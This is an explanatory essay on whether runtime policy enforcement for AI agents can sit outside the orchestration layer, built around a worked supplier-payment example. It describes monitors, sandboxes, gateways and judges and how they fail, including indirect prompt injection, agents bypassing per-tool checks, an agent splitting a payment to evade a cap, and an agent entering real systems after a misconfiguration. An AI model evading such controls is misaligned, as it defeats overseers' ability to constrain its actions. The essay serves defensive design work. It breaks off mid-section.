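# Whether runtime policy enforcement for AI agents can be independent of the orchestration layer

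## How an AI agent's actions are controlled, and what independence means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. It reads a request, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it treats the task as finished. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork, and give these agents access to files, mailboxes, databases and sometimes money. The orchestration layer is ordinary software that sits between the model and the tools. It supplies the model's context, passes the model's chosen actions to the tools and coordinates agents when several work together. For a single agent, engineers usually call this layer the harness. The platform, meaning the product and the company that supply this layer, often supplies the controls on the agent as well.

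Runtime policy enforcement means checking an agent's actions against rules while the agent works, and stopping the ones that break them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that checking in advance is not enough, because the user states a goal, the agent chooses the steps as it goes, and permission for one way of reaching the goal may not cover another. Agents also read text written by strangers, which can contain instructions the user never gave. Security engineers call this indirect prompt injection. People disagree about whether a component separate from the orchestration layer can do this enforcement, and the dispute is hard to follow because they use "independent" to mean several different things.

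### One payment, from request to bank

Suppliers' invoices at a small company might, for example, be paid by an agent whose only rule is that no supplier may receive more than £5,000 in a day. The company has already paid a printer, Harlow Print, £3,200 this morning, and another Harlow invoice for £2,400 has arrived. A clerk asks the agent to pay whatever came in overnight.

The harness builds the model's input from standing instructions (the system prompt), the clerk's request, a description of each tool and the text of the invoices. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the payment tool and gives a supplier, an account number, an amount and a reference. No money has moved yet. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes agents as operating systems, points out that a model by itself only turns text into probabilities for the next piece of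 text and has no side effects. The harness reads the call and starts the payment tool, an ordinary program on the same machine or on a server elsewhere. The tool attaches a credential, a secret key that the bank issued to the company, and sends the request over the network. The bank's server checks the key and moves the money.

This payment should fail because it would take Harlow's total for the day to £5,600. Several things could stop it. The model might decline to propose it, if the limit is still in its context and it adds correctly. A check can also sit between the model and the harness. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes one such check. The policies, a preview feature, make a second use of a language model to judge each proposed call. If the model rejects a call, Google's engine replaces the whole response with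 a denial message, so the harness never receives the call.

The harness can run its own check just before it starts the tool (a hook), or pause while another service checks the call. A gateway, a server that calls must pass through between agents and tools, can block a call. The operating system can deny the tool a network connection or kill its process. A sandbox, which confines a program by limiting the files, processes and network it can reach, also works at this level.

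Policy can also be enforced where the key is held, since the agent need not hold it. Zhou and Zhang describe a design in which a custodian keeps the key, confirms that the user approved the exact operation and carries it out itself. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a similar step for financial agents, in which a proposed action receives a temporary authorisation, valid only for that action, only after a check against the current mandate and policy. The last place is the bank's server, which can refuse anything the agent's side has allowed. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) combines control of the key with refusal at the server for cloud systems. A broker holds the authority to make changes, and the servers reject every credential except the broker's. These places differ in how many routes to the bank they cover and in how much an enforcer there can learn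 about the reason for a payment.

### Policies, decisions and enforcement

A policy is a rule, checkable by a machine or a judge, that specifies which actions an agent may take under which conditions. An enforcer is a component that can stop an action that breaks the policy. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes what an enforcer does with one tool call. Let *s* be the current state, which in the example is the amount Harlow has received today, and *t* the proposed call. A function Δ gives the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), and the policy Π labels every state Allow or Block. The enforcer holds the call, computes *s′* and looks up Π(*s′*).

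If *s* is £3,200 and *t* is a payment of £2,400, then *s′* is £5,600 and Π gives Block. The enforcer drops the call, leaves *s* at £3,200 and returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else. A payment of £1,800 would go through, since it would bring the total to exactly £5,000. The rule limits the running total rather than any single payment, so an enforcer with no record of the morning's payments could not apply it.

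Enforcing a policy involves two jobs. The decision point determines whether the policy allows an action, and the enforcement point lets the action through or stops it. One component can do both jobs, but often two components split them. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents, the orchestrator contacts an outside service before the agent uses a tool. According to Microsoft, it sends the service the user's prompt, the chat history, the tool's inputs and some identifiers. The service returns "approve" or "block", and Microsoft says the agent then invokes or skips the tool accordingly. The decision point is therefore outside the platform, while the enforcement point is inside it.

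That division matters most when something goes wrong, such as the outside service missing its one-second deadline to answer. When Microsoft announced the feature, no answer within that time counted as approval. According to later documentation from Pangea, a security vendor whose product plugs into this interface, Copilot Studio allows or blocks the action depending on how the customer has configured it. So if the £5,000 check takes 1.2 seconds, a setting inside the platform determines whether Harlow gets its £2,400, however good the outside check is.

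One decision point can also serve many enforcement points. Help Net Security's *Obsidian expands AI agent security with runtime policy enforcement* (2026) describes a commercial engine that works this way. Obsidian Security's own proxy applies the engine's decisions to tool calls, and gateways that the customer runs can query the same engine.

An instruction in a prompt does neither job. The company could write "never pay a supplier more than £5,000 in a day" into the system prompt, and the model would probably comply most of the time. But the model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the invoices, and nothing outside the model acts on it. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, puts it this way in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*: "A system prompt can describe a boundary. It cannot enforce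 one." He has a commercial interest in guardrails, but academic work supports him on this point. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *VIGIL* that the add-on packages agents use come with written rules, and that the surrounding software merely relies on the agent to follow them.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for enforcers since 1972. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a US Air Force panel's conclusions on the then new problem of letting people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user who was authorized to use the system and could run any program on it. An AI agent fits that description fairly well, because it has legitimate access, chooses its own steps, and may be steered by text that someone else wrote.

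The panel proposed a reference monitor, an enforcer that checks every program's attempts to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

Tamper-proofing comes first because a check is useless if the program it controls can change it. For the invoice agent, the checking code, the £5,000 figure, the running total and the switch that turns the check on all need this protection.

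The mechanism must always run because any program that escapes the check effectively becomes part of the security system, and must then be tamper-proof and small itself. For agents, this is the hardest requirement to meet. If other tools can use the company's bank key, an agent can make payments through them and bypass a check inside the payment tool. Li, Huang and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents and found access checks built into individual tools, so a restriction that held in one tool did not hold in the next. *Kairos* (2026) notes more generally that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls observes only the actions an agent declares. The remedy is to isolate the agent, since according to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the check.

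The mechanism must be small, because otherwise nobody can establish that it works. Anderson illustrated this with a Honeywell machine and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that restriction suspended. The hardware check therefore did not always run. GCOS III itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and people who had tried to break into it had succeeded.

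An orchestration layer is in roughly the same position as GCOS III. It is the large program that acts on the agent's behalf, with privileges the agent needs, so treating it as the monitor raises the same objection about size. That counts against enforcement inside the platform. The 1972 report also counts against add-on products, because the panel held that a system without security in its original design had little chance of gaining it by retrofit. Placing a language model outside the agent does not make the model small enough to pass the size test either. Li, Huang and colleagues grade current defences by Anderson's criteria. They find that prompt rules meet none of them, and they give only partial credit on verifiability to monitors whose correctness depends on a model.

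The three requirements do not determine what the policy contains. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) stresses that a reference monitor takes its policy as an input. If someone enters a limit of £50,000 instead of £5,000, even a perfect monitor will enforce the wrong limit. Researchers also tend to assume the requirements are met instead of showing that a deployment meets them. For instance, Solko-Breslin and colleagues' mathematical guarantees assume that an attacker cannot bypass the monitor, disable it or edit its policy.

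### Five senses of independence

Anderson's list does not include independence, but the panel raised two different ideas close to it. It wanted programs confined to what "an external authority" had permitted, and it faulted the systems of the day because their operating systems came from outside Air Force control. The debate about AI agents has added other ideas of independence.

In the most technical sense, independence means that the enforcer runs as a separate process with its own privileges, so the agent cannot alter it. Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, notes that an agent on a laptop typically inherits access to everything its user can reach, often including credentials held in memory. Running the checker as a second program under the same user account therefore does not put it beyond the agent's reach.

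Separate administration means that the people who maintain an agent do not control the policies it must follow. For example, the finance director sets the £5,000 limit, and the developer who maintains the agent cannot raise it. Large platforms can support this. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a central management project whose policies bind agents in other projects, so the teams that own those agents do not write the rules for them.

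Separate ownership means that another company makes or runs the enforcer. Copilot Studio's orchestrator can send its tool calls to Microsoft Defender, a separate component from the same vendor (Microsoft, 2026). Replacing Defender with an outside vendor's product changes who owns the decision point, but the platform still selects what information the decision point receives and still does the blocking.

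This is a reason to give the monitor separate sources of information. If the harness reports that Harlow has received £200 today, even a flawless outside monitor will approve the £2,400. Google's judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies. A Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security advises customers to put any fact a policy depends on into the agent's own system instructions. Another possible source is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sysdig, a security company, reports that the kernel records about seven processes for each action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026). This is a vendor's early figure, and seven processes are not seven hidden actions, but it shows that the log and the kernel record different things. For payments, the obvious second source is the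 bank's ledger.

In the remaining sense, independence means separate judgement, where something other than the model that proposed an action evaluates it. A model that misread an invoice may misread it again when the harness prompts it to recheck. *VIGIL* gives a related reason, that an agent trying to finish its task can mistake one completed check for another and treat a requirement as satisfied. Separate judgement is easy to add for the invoice limit, because a line of code can compare two numbers. For vaguer rules, the usual choice is another model, but this provides less independence than it seems to because the second model still reads text that the agent controls.

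None of these properties brings the others with it. The company could check its limit in any of the following ways.

| How the company checks the £5,000 limit | Own process and privileges | Other administrators | Other owner | Own information | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the agent's model, in a locked-down process that the same team runs, reads the conversation | yes | no | no | no | no |
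| The harness asks the agent's model to check, in words that only the finance director can change | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Another company's plug-in, inside the harness, puts the question to the agent's model | no | no | yes | no | no |
| The harness asks the agent's model again, with the bank's ledger in front of it | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Code in the harness adds up the harness's own record of payments | no | no | no | no | yes |
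| The bank applies a daily limit per payee | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An arrangement with more yeses is not necessarily better at catching bad payments. The code in the harness would catch the £5,600 more reliably than any of the four arrangements above it that rely on a model, provided its record is right. The bank's limit has a yes in every column, but it would allow payment of a forged Harlow invoice for £1,000 because the bank's server has no invoice to check. Real products can be independent in some ways and not others. In Google's, the check runs outside the agent and the customer's legal team can write the rules, but the vendor is the same and the evidence is the agent's own conversation.

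### Three positions

Some people want enforcement outside the platform, with a component that the platform's maker does not control both deciding which actions to allow and blocking the rest. The analyst firm Forrester takes a similar view, dividing agent software into three planes, one of them for control. Others want enforcement inside the platform because the orchestration layer already handles the agent's tool calls and has the most information about what the agent is doing. A third group would separate the rules from the point of enforcement. The company would keep its policies in one place under its own authority, and whichever component is best suited, including the platform, would apply them.

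The positions differ on four questions. The first is whether every payment can be made to pass through a separate enforcer, or whether some other route to the bank will always remain. The second is whether an enforcer that receives an amount and an account number can tell a proper payment from an improper one without the invoice and the clerk's request. The third is whether an agent vendor may have reason to block its agents less strictly than its customers would like. The fourth is whether to check a payment before it leaves, while it is pending, or afterwards, when the company may have to ask Harlow for its money back.

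## The case for enforcement outside the orchestration layer

Forrester made the case for outside enforcement in December 2025 in *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, which sorts agent products by function. Products in the build plane help developers make agents, and products in the orchestration plane fit those agents into business processes. Products in a third group, the control plane, keep an inventory of a company's agents, apply the company's policies to them at runtime and let staff intervene. Forrester's central claim is that "governance must sit outside both planes", meaning the build and orchestration planes.

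It gives two reasons. The first is that large companies run agents from several vendors, and no single vendor's platform can apply one set of rules to all of them. The second is that oversight has to keep working when an agent or its runtime behaves unpredictably, and oversight that runs in the same loop as the agent may not. The second reason is close to Anderson's requirement that enforcement be tamper-proof.

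Forrester calls this arrangement "out-of-band", a term network engineers use for a separate connection to a machine, used when the normal one fails. The term suits monitoring and emergency stops, but not blocking a single payment. A component outside the payment's path can suspend the agent or revoke its key, but it can stop Harlow's £2,400 payment in particular only if something in the path holds the payment until that component responds.

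Forrester's three comparisons are decent evidence for separate administration but little evidence about where to put the enforcer, because none involves checking an action before it happens. Only the Airbnb example involves runtime enforcement. As Forrester describes it, guardrails outside the service under test automatically halt an experiment when its metrics drift too far, but by then harm has already begun to show in the figures. The other two examples are mostly institutional review. JPMorgan has a model-risk function that validates and monitors models independently of the teams that build them. Forrester cites Singapore's FEAT principles for banks (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) for independent oversight, audit trails and accountable human decisions.

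Forrester repeated the thesis in a follow-up, *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026), and reported a poll of 47 technology vendors. Of these, 79% recognized control planes as a distinct product category and 40% said customers were asking to buy one. Forrester also conceded that companies struggle to build a control plane that works across vendors because the standards are incomplete. Another analyst, Dunlap, wrote in July in *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches* (2026) that it was still controversial whether to manage agents through a control plane or through orchestration frameworks.

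### Guardian agents, and who earns money from them

Gartner uses the term "guardian agents" for AI-based systems that supervise other AI systems. In a June 2025 announcement, Gartner (2025) divided them into three types: reviewers, which check what an AI system has written; monitors, which track actions so that someone can follow up; and protectors, the only enforcers of the three, which adjust or block actions during operation. Gartner argued at the time that software has to do some of the supervising because people cannot keep up with many agents communicating with one another. It predicted that guardian agents would take 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030, but it did not argue in the announcement that they should be independent of the platforms.

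In its *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* of February 2026, Gartner expects companies to need "independent guardian agent layers" that work across clouds and platforms. Orchid Security, which sells identity software, quotes the guide at length in an article for The Hacker News. Orchid argues that a cloud provider can supervise agents in its own ecosystem but loses that ability once they delegate work or call tools elsewhere. The guide's six ways to deliver guardian agents also include modules embedded in agent platforms and extensions to the orchestration layer, so Gartner does not limit them to independent layers. Gartner also describes most deployments as prototypes or pilots.

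All the sources cited in the last few paragraphs have something to sell. Gartner and Forrester sell research to companies choosing products, and Forrester's announcement invites vendors of control planes to brief it. Vendors can then use a listing as advertising. Airia (2026), which sells such a product, cites its inclusion in a Forrester survey as a sign that the category is "distinct and necessary". The arguments may still be right, but the forecast and the poll mostly measure interest among sellers, so the case for outside enforcement has to rest on what it can do technically.

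### One limit and two platforms

The best technical case involves a second agent. Suppose the company's purchasing team runs one on another vendor's platform, and it can also pay suppliers. On a day when Harlow Print has received nothing, the accounts agent proposes to pay it £4,000 for brochures, and the purchasing agent proposes to pay it £4,000 for signs. Each platform compares £4,000 with the £5,000 limit, finds no earlier payment in its own records and allows the call. Both checks work as designed, but Harlow receives £8,000.

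*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that when two or more agents share any budget, two of them can together exceed it even if each one's spend is valid from the same starting point. With a budget of 10 and nothing spent, each agent may validly spend 6, for a total of 12. Better models and more careful checks do not help, because neither agent can see the combined total.

Heng also tested remedies on a team of three agents that shared a limit of 20 command runs. Without a remedy, the team exceeded the limit in all five trials. When Heng showed the agents a live count, the median number of runs fell from 70 to 29, but the team still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. When the harness kept the count and blocked the twenty-first run, no trial went over. The sample is small and covers one model, but the difference between showing agents the count and enforcing the limit is large.

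The harness, which is part of the orchestration layer, refused the twenty-first run. Heng's result therefore supports making one component responsible for the total, but it doesn't show whether that component should be inside or outside the orchestration layer. The second platform is a reason to put it outside, because neither vendor's harness receives the other's payments. Either one vendor must track the total for both platforms, or something else must.

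Splitting the limit avoids the need for a shared enforcer. Heng gave the agents fixed shares of the 20 runs, 14 and 6, and again saw no overspending. The company could give each platform £2,500 a day for Harlow. Each could then enforce its share alone, but neither could pay a £4,000 invoice, even on a day when the other had spent nothing. The bank could also enforce the combined limit if it offers a daily limit per payee and both agents pay from the same account.

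Many limits on agents have no outside party, such as a bank, to enforce them. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* (August 2026) describes five agents that each contact the same customer on the same day, when company policy allows one contact. It also describes an agent that gets around a $1,000 cap on single payments by splitting a $5,000 payment into five. Forrester calls such cases unsolved. That seems too strong for the split payment, because a limit on the running total would catch whichever part went over. It is fair for rules about purpose, such as whether an agent is still pursuing what the user asked for, because no ledger can settle those.

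One remedy Forrester describes for the split payment supports the opposing case, because it enforces policy inside the orchestration layer. The vendor's process engine ties every payment to an invoice number and accepts only one payment per number, however many processes the agent starts. This works for whatever runs on that engine, but an agent on a second engine would need access to the same list of numbers.

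### Reserving the money before it moves

A shared ledger is still not enough if the two agents act at nearly the same moment. When the accounts agent requests £4,000, the enforcer could read a shared total of £0 and approve the payment. Before the bank confirms it, the enforcer could read £0 again for the purchasing agent and approve another £4,000. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget, describes an experiment that deliberately reproduced this fault, known as a race. One version of the code checked the budget before each model call and recorded the spending afterwards, while the other locked the budget and reserved the money before the call. The budget was 60 units and each of three simultaneous agents needed to reserve 31, so only one reservation could fit.

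The same method works for Harlow. Let *L* be the daily limit, *P* the amount already paid and *R* the amount reserved for payments in progress. When an agent asks to pay an amount *a*, the enforcer tests whether

*P* + *R* + *a* ≤ *L*

and, if so, adds *a* to *R*. It must do both as one indivisible step, so that no other request can read the ledger in between. This is what "atomic" means. The accounts agent's request passes, since 0 + 0 + 4,000 is under 5,000, and *R* becomes £4,000. The purchasing agent's request arrives two milliseconds later and fails, since 0 + 4,000 + 4,000 is over. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime with budgets of this kind, draws the distinction in similar terms: a preliminary check can reject a request that is too large, but it holds nothing for a request that fits.

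If the bank confirms the payment, the enforcer moves £4,000 from *R* to *P*. If the payment certainly never started, the enforcer removes the £4,000 from *R*, and the purchasing agent can try again. If the connection breaks after the request has gone out, nobody at the company knows whether the money moved. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the reservation charged while the outcome is uncertain, and does not let one reservation cover two separate operations. The second rule matters because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the accounts agent sends the £4,000 again, it needs a new reservation, and the ledger has room for only £1,000.

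This caution causes false blocks. If the bank never received the first request, Harlow is still owed money, but the enforcer won't release it until someone checks the bank's records. The alternative is to risk paying twice, and a budget system cannot recover money once it has been sent. *Agent libOS* notes that an accounting failure after an outside effect cannot undo the effect.

In *Token Budgets* the lock was inside one program. When two platforms share a limit, the lock has to be in a service both must use, in practice a gateway or whoever holds the bank key. The shared limit is therefore a strong reason to have one outside component with a narrow job, but a much weaker reason to move every other check out of the platforms.

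### OpenShell, a working design

NVIDIA's open-source runtime, OpenShell, puts a good deal of enforcement outside the agent's process. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) gives an independent description of its parts. The agent runs in a sandbox with a broker, a small process without special privileges. A separate supervisor, normally in its own container, decides what may leave the sandbox. A management component starts the supervisors and gives them their policies. NVIDIA calls this component the gateway, although the agent's outbound traffic goes through the supervisor.

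When the invoice agent's payment tool tries to connect to the bank, the broker intercepts the attempt and forwards it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the request against the policy, attaches the real bank key, opens the connection itself and relays the data. An outer barrier blocks every network path from the sandbox except the channel to its supervisor. The payment tool holds only a placeholder for the key, so an agent that ignored its instructions would have neither a usable key nor a direct route to the bank.

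OpenShell's design has moved policy enforcement away from the agent over time. *Steerability via constraints* (July 2026) lists the supervisor as a component inside the sandbox, but NVIDIA now describes the supervisor as enforcing policy outside the agent's workload.

OpenShell restricts an agent's files, processes, network connections and credentials. According to NVIDIA's current documentation, the file rules limit the agent to declared paths, and the process rules block attempts to gain more privileges. OpenShell locks both sets of rules when it creates the sandbox. An operator can change the network rules and withdraw credentials while the agent runs, and so could cut the invoice agent off from the bank mid-task. For ordinary web traffic, the network rules can also distinguish between kinds of request to the same service, so they could let the agent read a balance but not send a payment.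 The documentation lists Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI among the coding agents that can run this way, so one set of controls can apply to harnesses from different companies.

These rules are stateless, meaning that they evaluate each request on its own. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor checks the destination and the calling program, and allows the connection if the pair matches a policy. It does not check earlier payments. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces individual least-privilege policies per agent* (2026) explains that each sandbox also has its own policy, which OpenShell enforces independently of the others. If the company put both its agents into OpenShell, each £4,000 payment would go from a permitted program to a permitted address, and Harlow would again receive £8,000. Although OpenShell has the separate process and the separate key, its standard rules would still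 miss the case that best supports enforcement outside the orchestration layer.

The company could fill the gap itself. NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware* describes a hook through which the supervisor sends traffic to a checking service that the operator supplies. The service receives a request after the network check and before the supervisor adds the key, and can allow, change or deny it. NVIDIA's examples are removing secrets and rejecting prohibited content. A service that read the amount, reserved it in a shared ledger and denied the second £4,000 request would fit the same interface and never handle the bank key.

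The service would have blind spots, though, because the hook cannot inspect compressed response bodies or several kinds of non-web traffic. If the bank compresses its confirmations, the service would have to consult the bank's records to learn whether a reservation had become a payment. NVIDIA also warns that the interface is still changing, so the company would have to maintain the service as OpenShell develops. A purchasing agent hosted on its vendor's machines would be outside OpenShell, so its payments would need another route through the same ledger.

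### Outages

A component that every payment must pass through can stop every payment. People usually cite CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' Windows machines. On 19 July 2024 the company released a faulty configuration update. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike relied on testing from March and withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed about 8.5 million devices by then. That was under 1% of Windows machines, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. About 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

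Like CrowdStrike's software, a supervisor can be dangerous if one supplier changes it everywhere at once. An operator can reduce that danger by trying an update on a few agents first and keeping the previous version ready. The comparison is imperfect because CrowdStrike's software brought down the operating system underneath it. A supervisor in a separate container can fail and leave the machine running, though the agent cannot reach the bank in the meantime.

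Even an enforcer that never fails disastrously adds some downtime. If the platform and the enforcer each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are working about 99.8% of the time, so the hours in a year when the agent cannot pay anyone roughly double, from about nine to seventeen and a half. If the accounts agent and the purchasing agent share an enforcer, both stop when it fails, whereas separate enforcers would usually fail at different times.

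Someone must decide in advance what an agent may do while the enforcer is down. The system can fail open, which lets actions proceed unchecked, or fail closed, which makes them wait. OpenShell's middleware blocks the affected traffic by default. OpenShell's outer barrier has a similar effect, because a sandbox whose supervisor has stopped has no other way to send traffic out. Blocking is probably right for invoices, since Harlow can wait an hour for its money more easily than the company can recover a payment it should not have made. But for an agent that engineers use to diagnose a failing website, an hour without access could be worse than the mistakes the enforcer prevents.

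The choice can differ by action. Ariel Assaraf of Coralogix tells Help Net Security that requiring human approval for everything made agents nearly useless during incidents, and he recommends stricter controls for actions that are harder to reverse. By the same logic, balance lookups could go ahead during an outage while payments wait. The company could also give each platform a small fixed share of Harlow's limit, say £500, to spend without checking the ledger. It would have to subtract both shares from the shared total beforehand, or combined spending could exceed the limit during an outage.

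### Compromise

An enforcer that holds other people's keys is an attractive target for attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway between applications and AI models, on the public repository for Python software. These versions, which were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March, contained code to steal cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. Customers who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image uses fixed versions of the packages it depends on.

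LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through a security scanner that it used when preparing releases. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* explains that LiteLLM was an appealing target because it usually sits between applications and several AI providers, and often has access to the keys for all of them. LiteLLM later fixed an unrelated flaw that could, under some conditions, have let outsiders reach the gateway's management functions without logging in. Neither episode involved a payment enforcer, since LiteLLM mainly routes requests to models, but a server that holds the company's bank key would be at least as attractive to attackers.

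Supporters of outside enforcement can answer that the key has to be stored somewhere. If each platform holds its own copy, the company has more copies to protect and more places to revoke them. Keeping the key only in the enforcer reduces the number of possible thefts, though each one would do more damage. The company can limit that damage by giving the enforcer a key that works only for payments and keeping the bank's own daily limit as a backstop. The unaffected container image also suggests that ordinary care with software versions would have been enough in March.

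### Misconfiguration

A separate operator can misconfigure a sound enforcer. In Assaraf's example, a 2026 cybersecurity test of Google's Gemini, a configuration error gave the agent internet access, and it entered three real systems before it stopped. He concludes that the test lacked controls outside the model, such as network isolation, a list of permitted targets and an independent authorization check. The case partly weakens his argument, because the boundary that failed was already outside the model. Another outside control would have helped only if someone had configured it correctly.

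Heng ran into a less visible version of the same problem. In an early round of 27 trials, the guard on the shared budget made no difference to the results because it was counting entries in an internal ledger, while the limit that mattered was on shell commands. Teams had issued between 22 and 67 of those against a limit of 20. A payment enforcer could fail in the same way, without crashing and with a log that looked normal, if it added up invoices approved when the policy concerned money sent.

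One reply is to test the restrictions before the agent starts. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents under tight restrictions, runs a set of probes in every new sandbox. Some check that each forbidden operation fails, some try to get around the restrictions, and others check that permitted operations still work. If a required probe gives the wrong result, the evaluators discard the sandbox and start a new one.

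OpenShell offers a different safeguard, a policy prover that uses formal logic to check whether the permissions a policy grants stay within boundaries the operator has defined. It either proves that they do or produces a specific action that would exceed them. This can find a mistake that nobody thought to test for, but only among the permissions it models, and only if the boundaries are right. The company would also want to test the installed system. Each morning it could send the enforcer a £5,001 payment to a dummy supplier, which must fail, and then a £4,999 payment, which must pass. The first payment would expose a limit mistyped as £50,000, which the prover would miss if the boundary contained the same mistake.

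## The case for enforcement inside the platform

The main argument for enforcing policy inside the platform, and a good one, is that the harness has context that an enforcer at the network boundary lacks. When the invoice agent proposes to pay Harlow £2,400, the harness already holds the clerk's request, the invoice, the agent's plan and a record of every call in the session. The boundary enforcer receives only an amount and an account number, so it can't check whether the clerk asked for a payment.

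Sub-agents strengthen the case for enforcement inside the platform. Suppose the accounts agent hands the payment to a second agent that only makes payments. The second agent receives "pay Harlow £2,400" where a user's message normally goes, so a monitor that examined only this agent would conclude that a person had ordered the payment. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, therefore checks such tasks when they are delegated. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check can still recognize the task at that point as an agent's choice rather than a user's request.

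The harness can also explain a refusal. If a firewall drops the connection to the bank, the agent receives what looks like a network fault and may try again. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, supports both "deny", which stops a step inside the agent's loop, and "steer", which returns a correction and lets the model retry. In one demonstration, a banking agent drafts an email that contains a customer's full account number. The check returns an instruction to keep only the last four digits and round the balance, the agent redrafts the email, and it goes out.

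For Harlow, the correction might be that £1,800 of today's limit remains and that the agent should hold the invoice until tomorrow. Without the instruction to wait, the agent might pay the £1,800 and underpay Harlow. An outside gateway can also return a reason, so this advantage is mainly over firewalls and sandboxes rather than outside enforcement in general.

The other two advantages are speed and having a single supplier. A check in the same program adds very little delay because nothing crosses a network, and a customer with one supplier knows whom to call when a check goes wrong. Anthropic documents a fault that can occur when a company routes Claude Code's traffic through its own gateway. If the gateway cuts off or rewrites the results of a safety review, Claude Code refuses the action. Having one supplier should make such faults easier to trace, but the customer still bears the consequences.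 *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, as saying, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

### A coded rule in the harness

The simplest enforcer inside a platform is a rule that the harness evaluates before it starts a tool. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response if all the conditions are true. One of their own examples pauses a bank transfer when the recipient is not a family member. Adapted to the invoice agent, a rule could read:

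```
rule @supplier_daily_limit
trigger
    PaySupplier
check
    would_exceed_daily_limit(5000)
enforce
    stop
end
```

The trigger fires after the agent has chosen a payment and before the payment tool runs. The company's developer writes the condition, a function that returns true if the payment would take the supplier's total for the day over £5,000, as Harlow's would. The function has to get that total from a ledger because the current conversation does not contain payments from earlier sessions.

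The last part of the rule sets the response to a violation. In AgentSpec, "stop" ends the agent's whole task, so the other overnight invoices would also stay unpaid. A second response asks the user to decide, but then the clerk could approve the £5,600 even though the finance director set the limit. A third reports the violation to the model, which then makes a new plan. This response probably suits Harlow best, provided the harness checks the new plan too. A fourth runs an action chosen in advance, such as moving the invoice to tomorrow's list.

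Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a widely used toolkit for agents, and tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. For coding agents they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent proposed 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 belonged to two categories in which inspection showed that the agent had not written the requested fault. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. Of the remaining 31 misses, 22 were in the category for side-channel flaws, which leak information indirectly and are hard to recognize from a pattern. The researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless.

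For an agent controlling a robot, the rules eliminated hazardous outcomes in all ten categories of danger, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios. These are good results, for rules whose writers knew the dangers in advance. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of o1's rules banned the robot from pouring anything, which would also stop it from watering a houseplant. The invoice limit avoids most of this difficulty because the finance director already knows the rule and can state it as a number.

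Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for coding agents, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds. The response can take much longer, since a model needs time to run again and a person may not be available immediately.

### Claude Code's auto mode

A coded rule can enforce a limit, but it can't determine whether the instruction "pay whatever came in overnight" covers an invoice that arrived overnight but is dated last March. Platforms use a second model to judge such questions. Anthropic and OpenAI each supply a judge for their own coding agent, so these judges are first-party monitors.

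Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands, and they accepted 93% of the requests. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a judge makes most of these decisions instead. The agent can read files, search them and edit within the current project without review, since these actions can do little harm that the user can't undo. The judge reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the creation of sub-agents, so it would also review a payment.

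The judge works in two stages. It first outputs yes or no as a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, the same model examines the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the second, which takes more compute, rarely runs.

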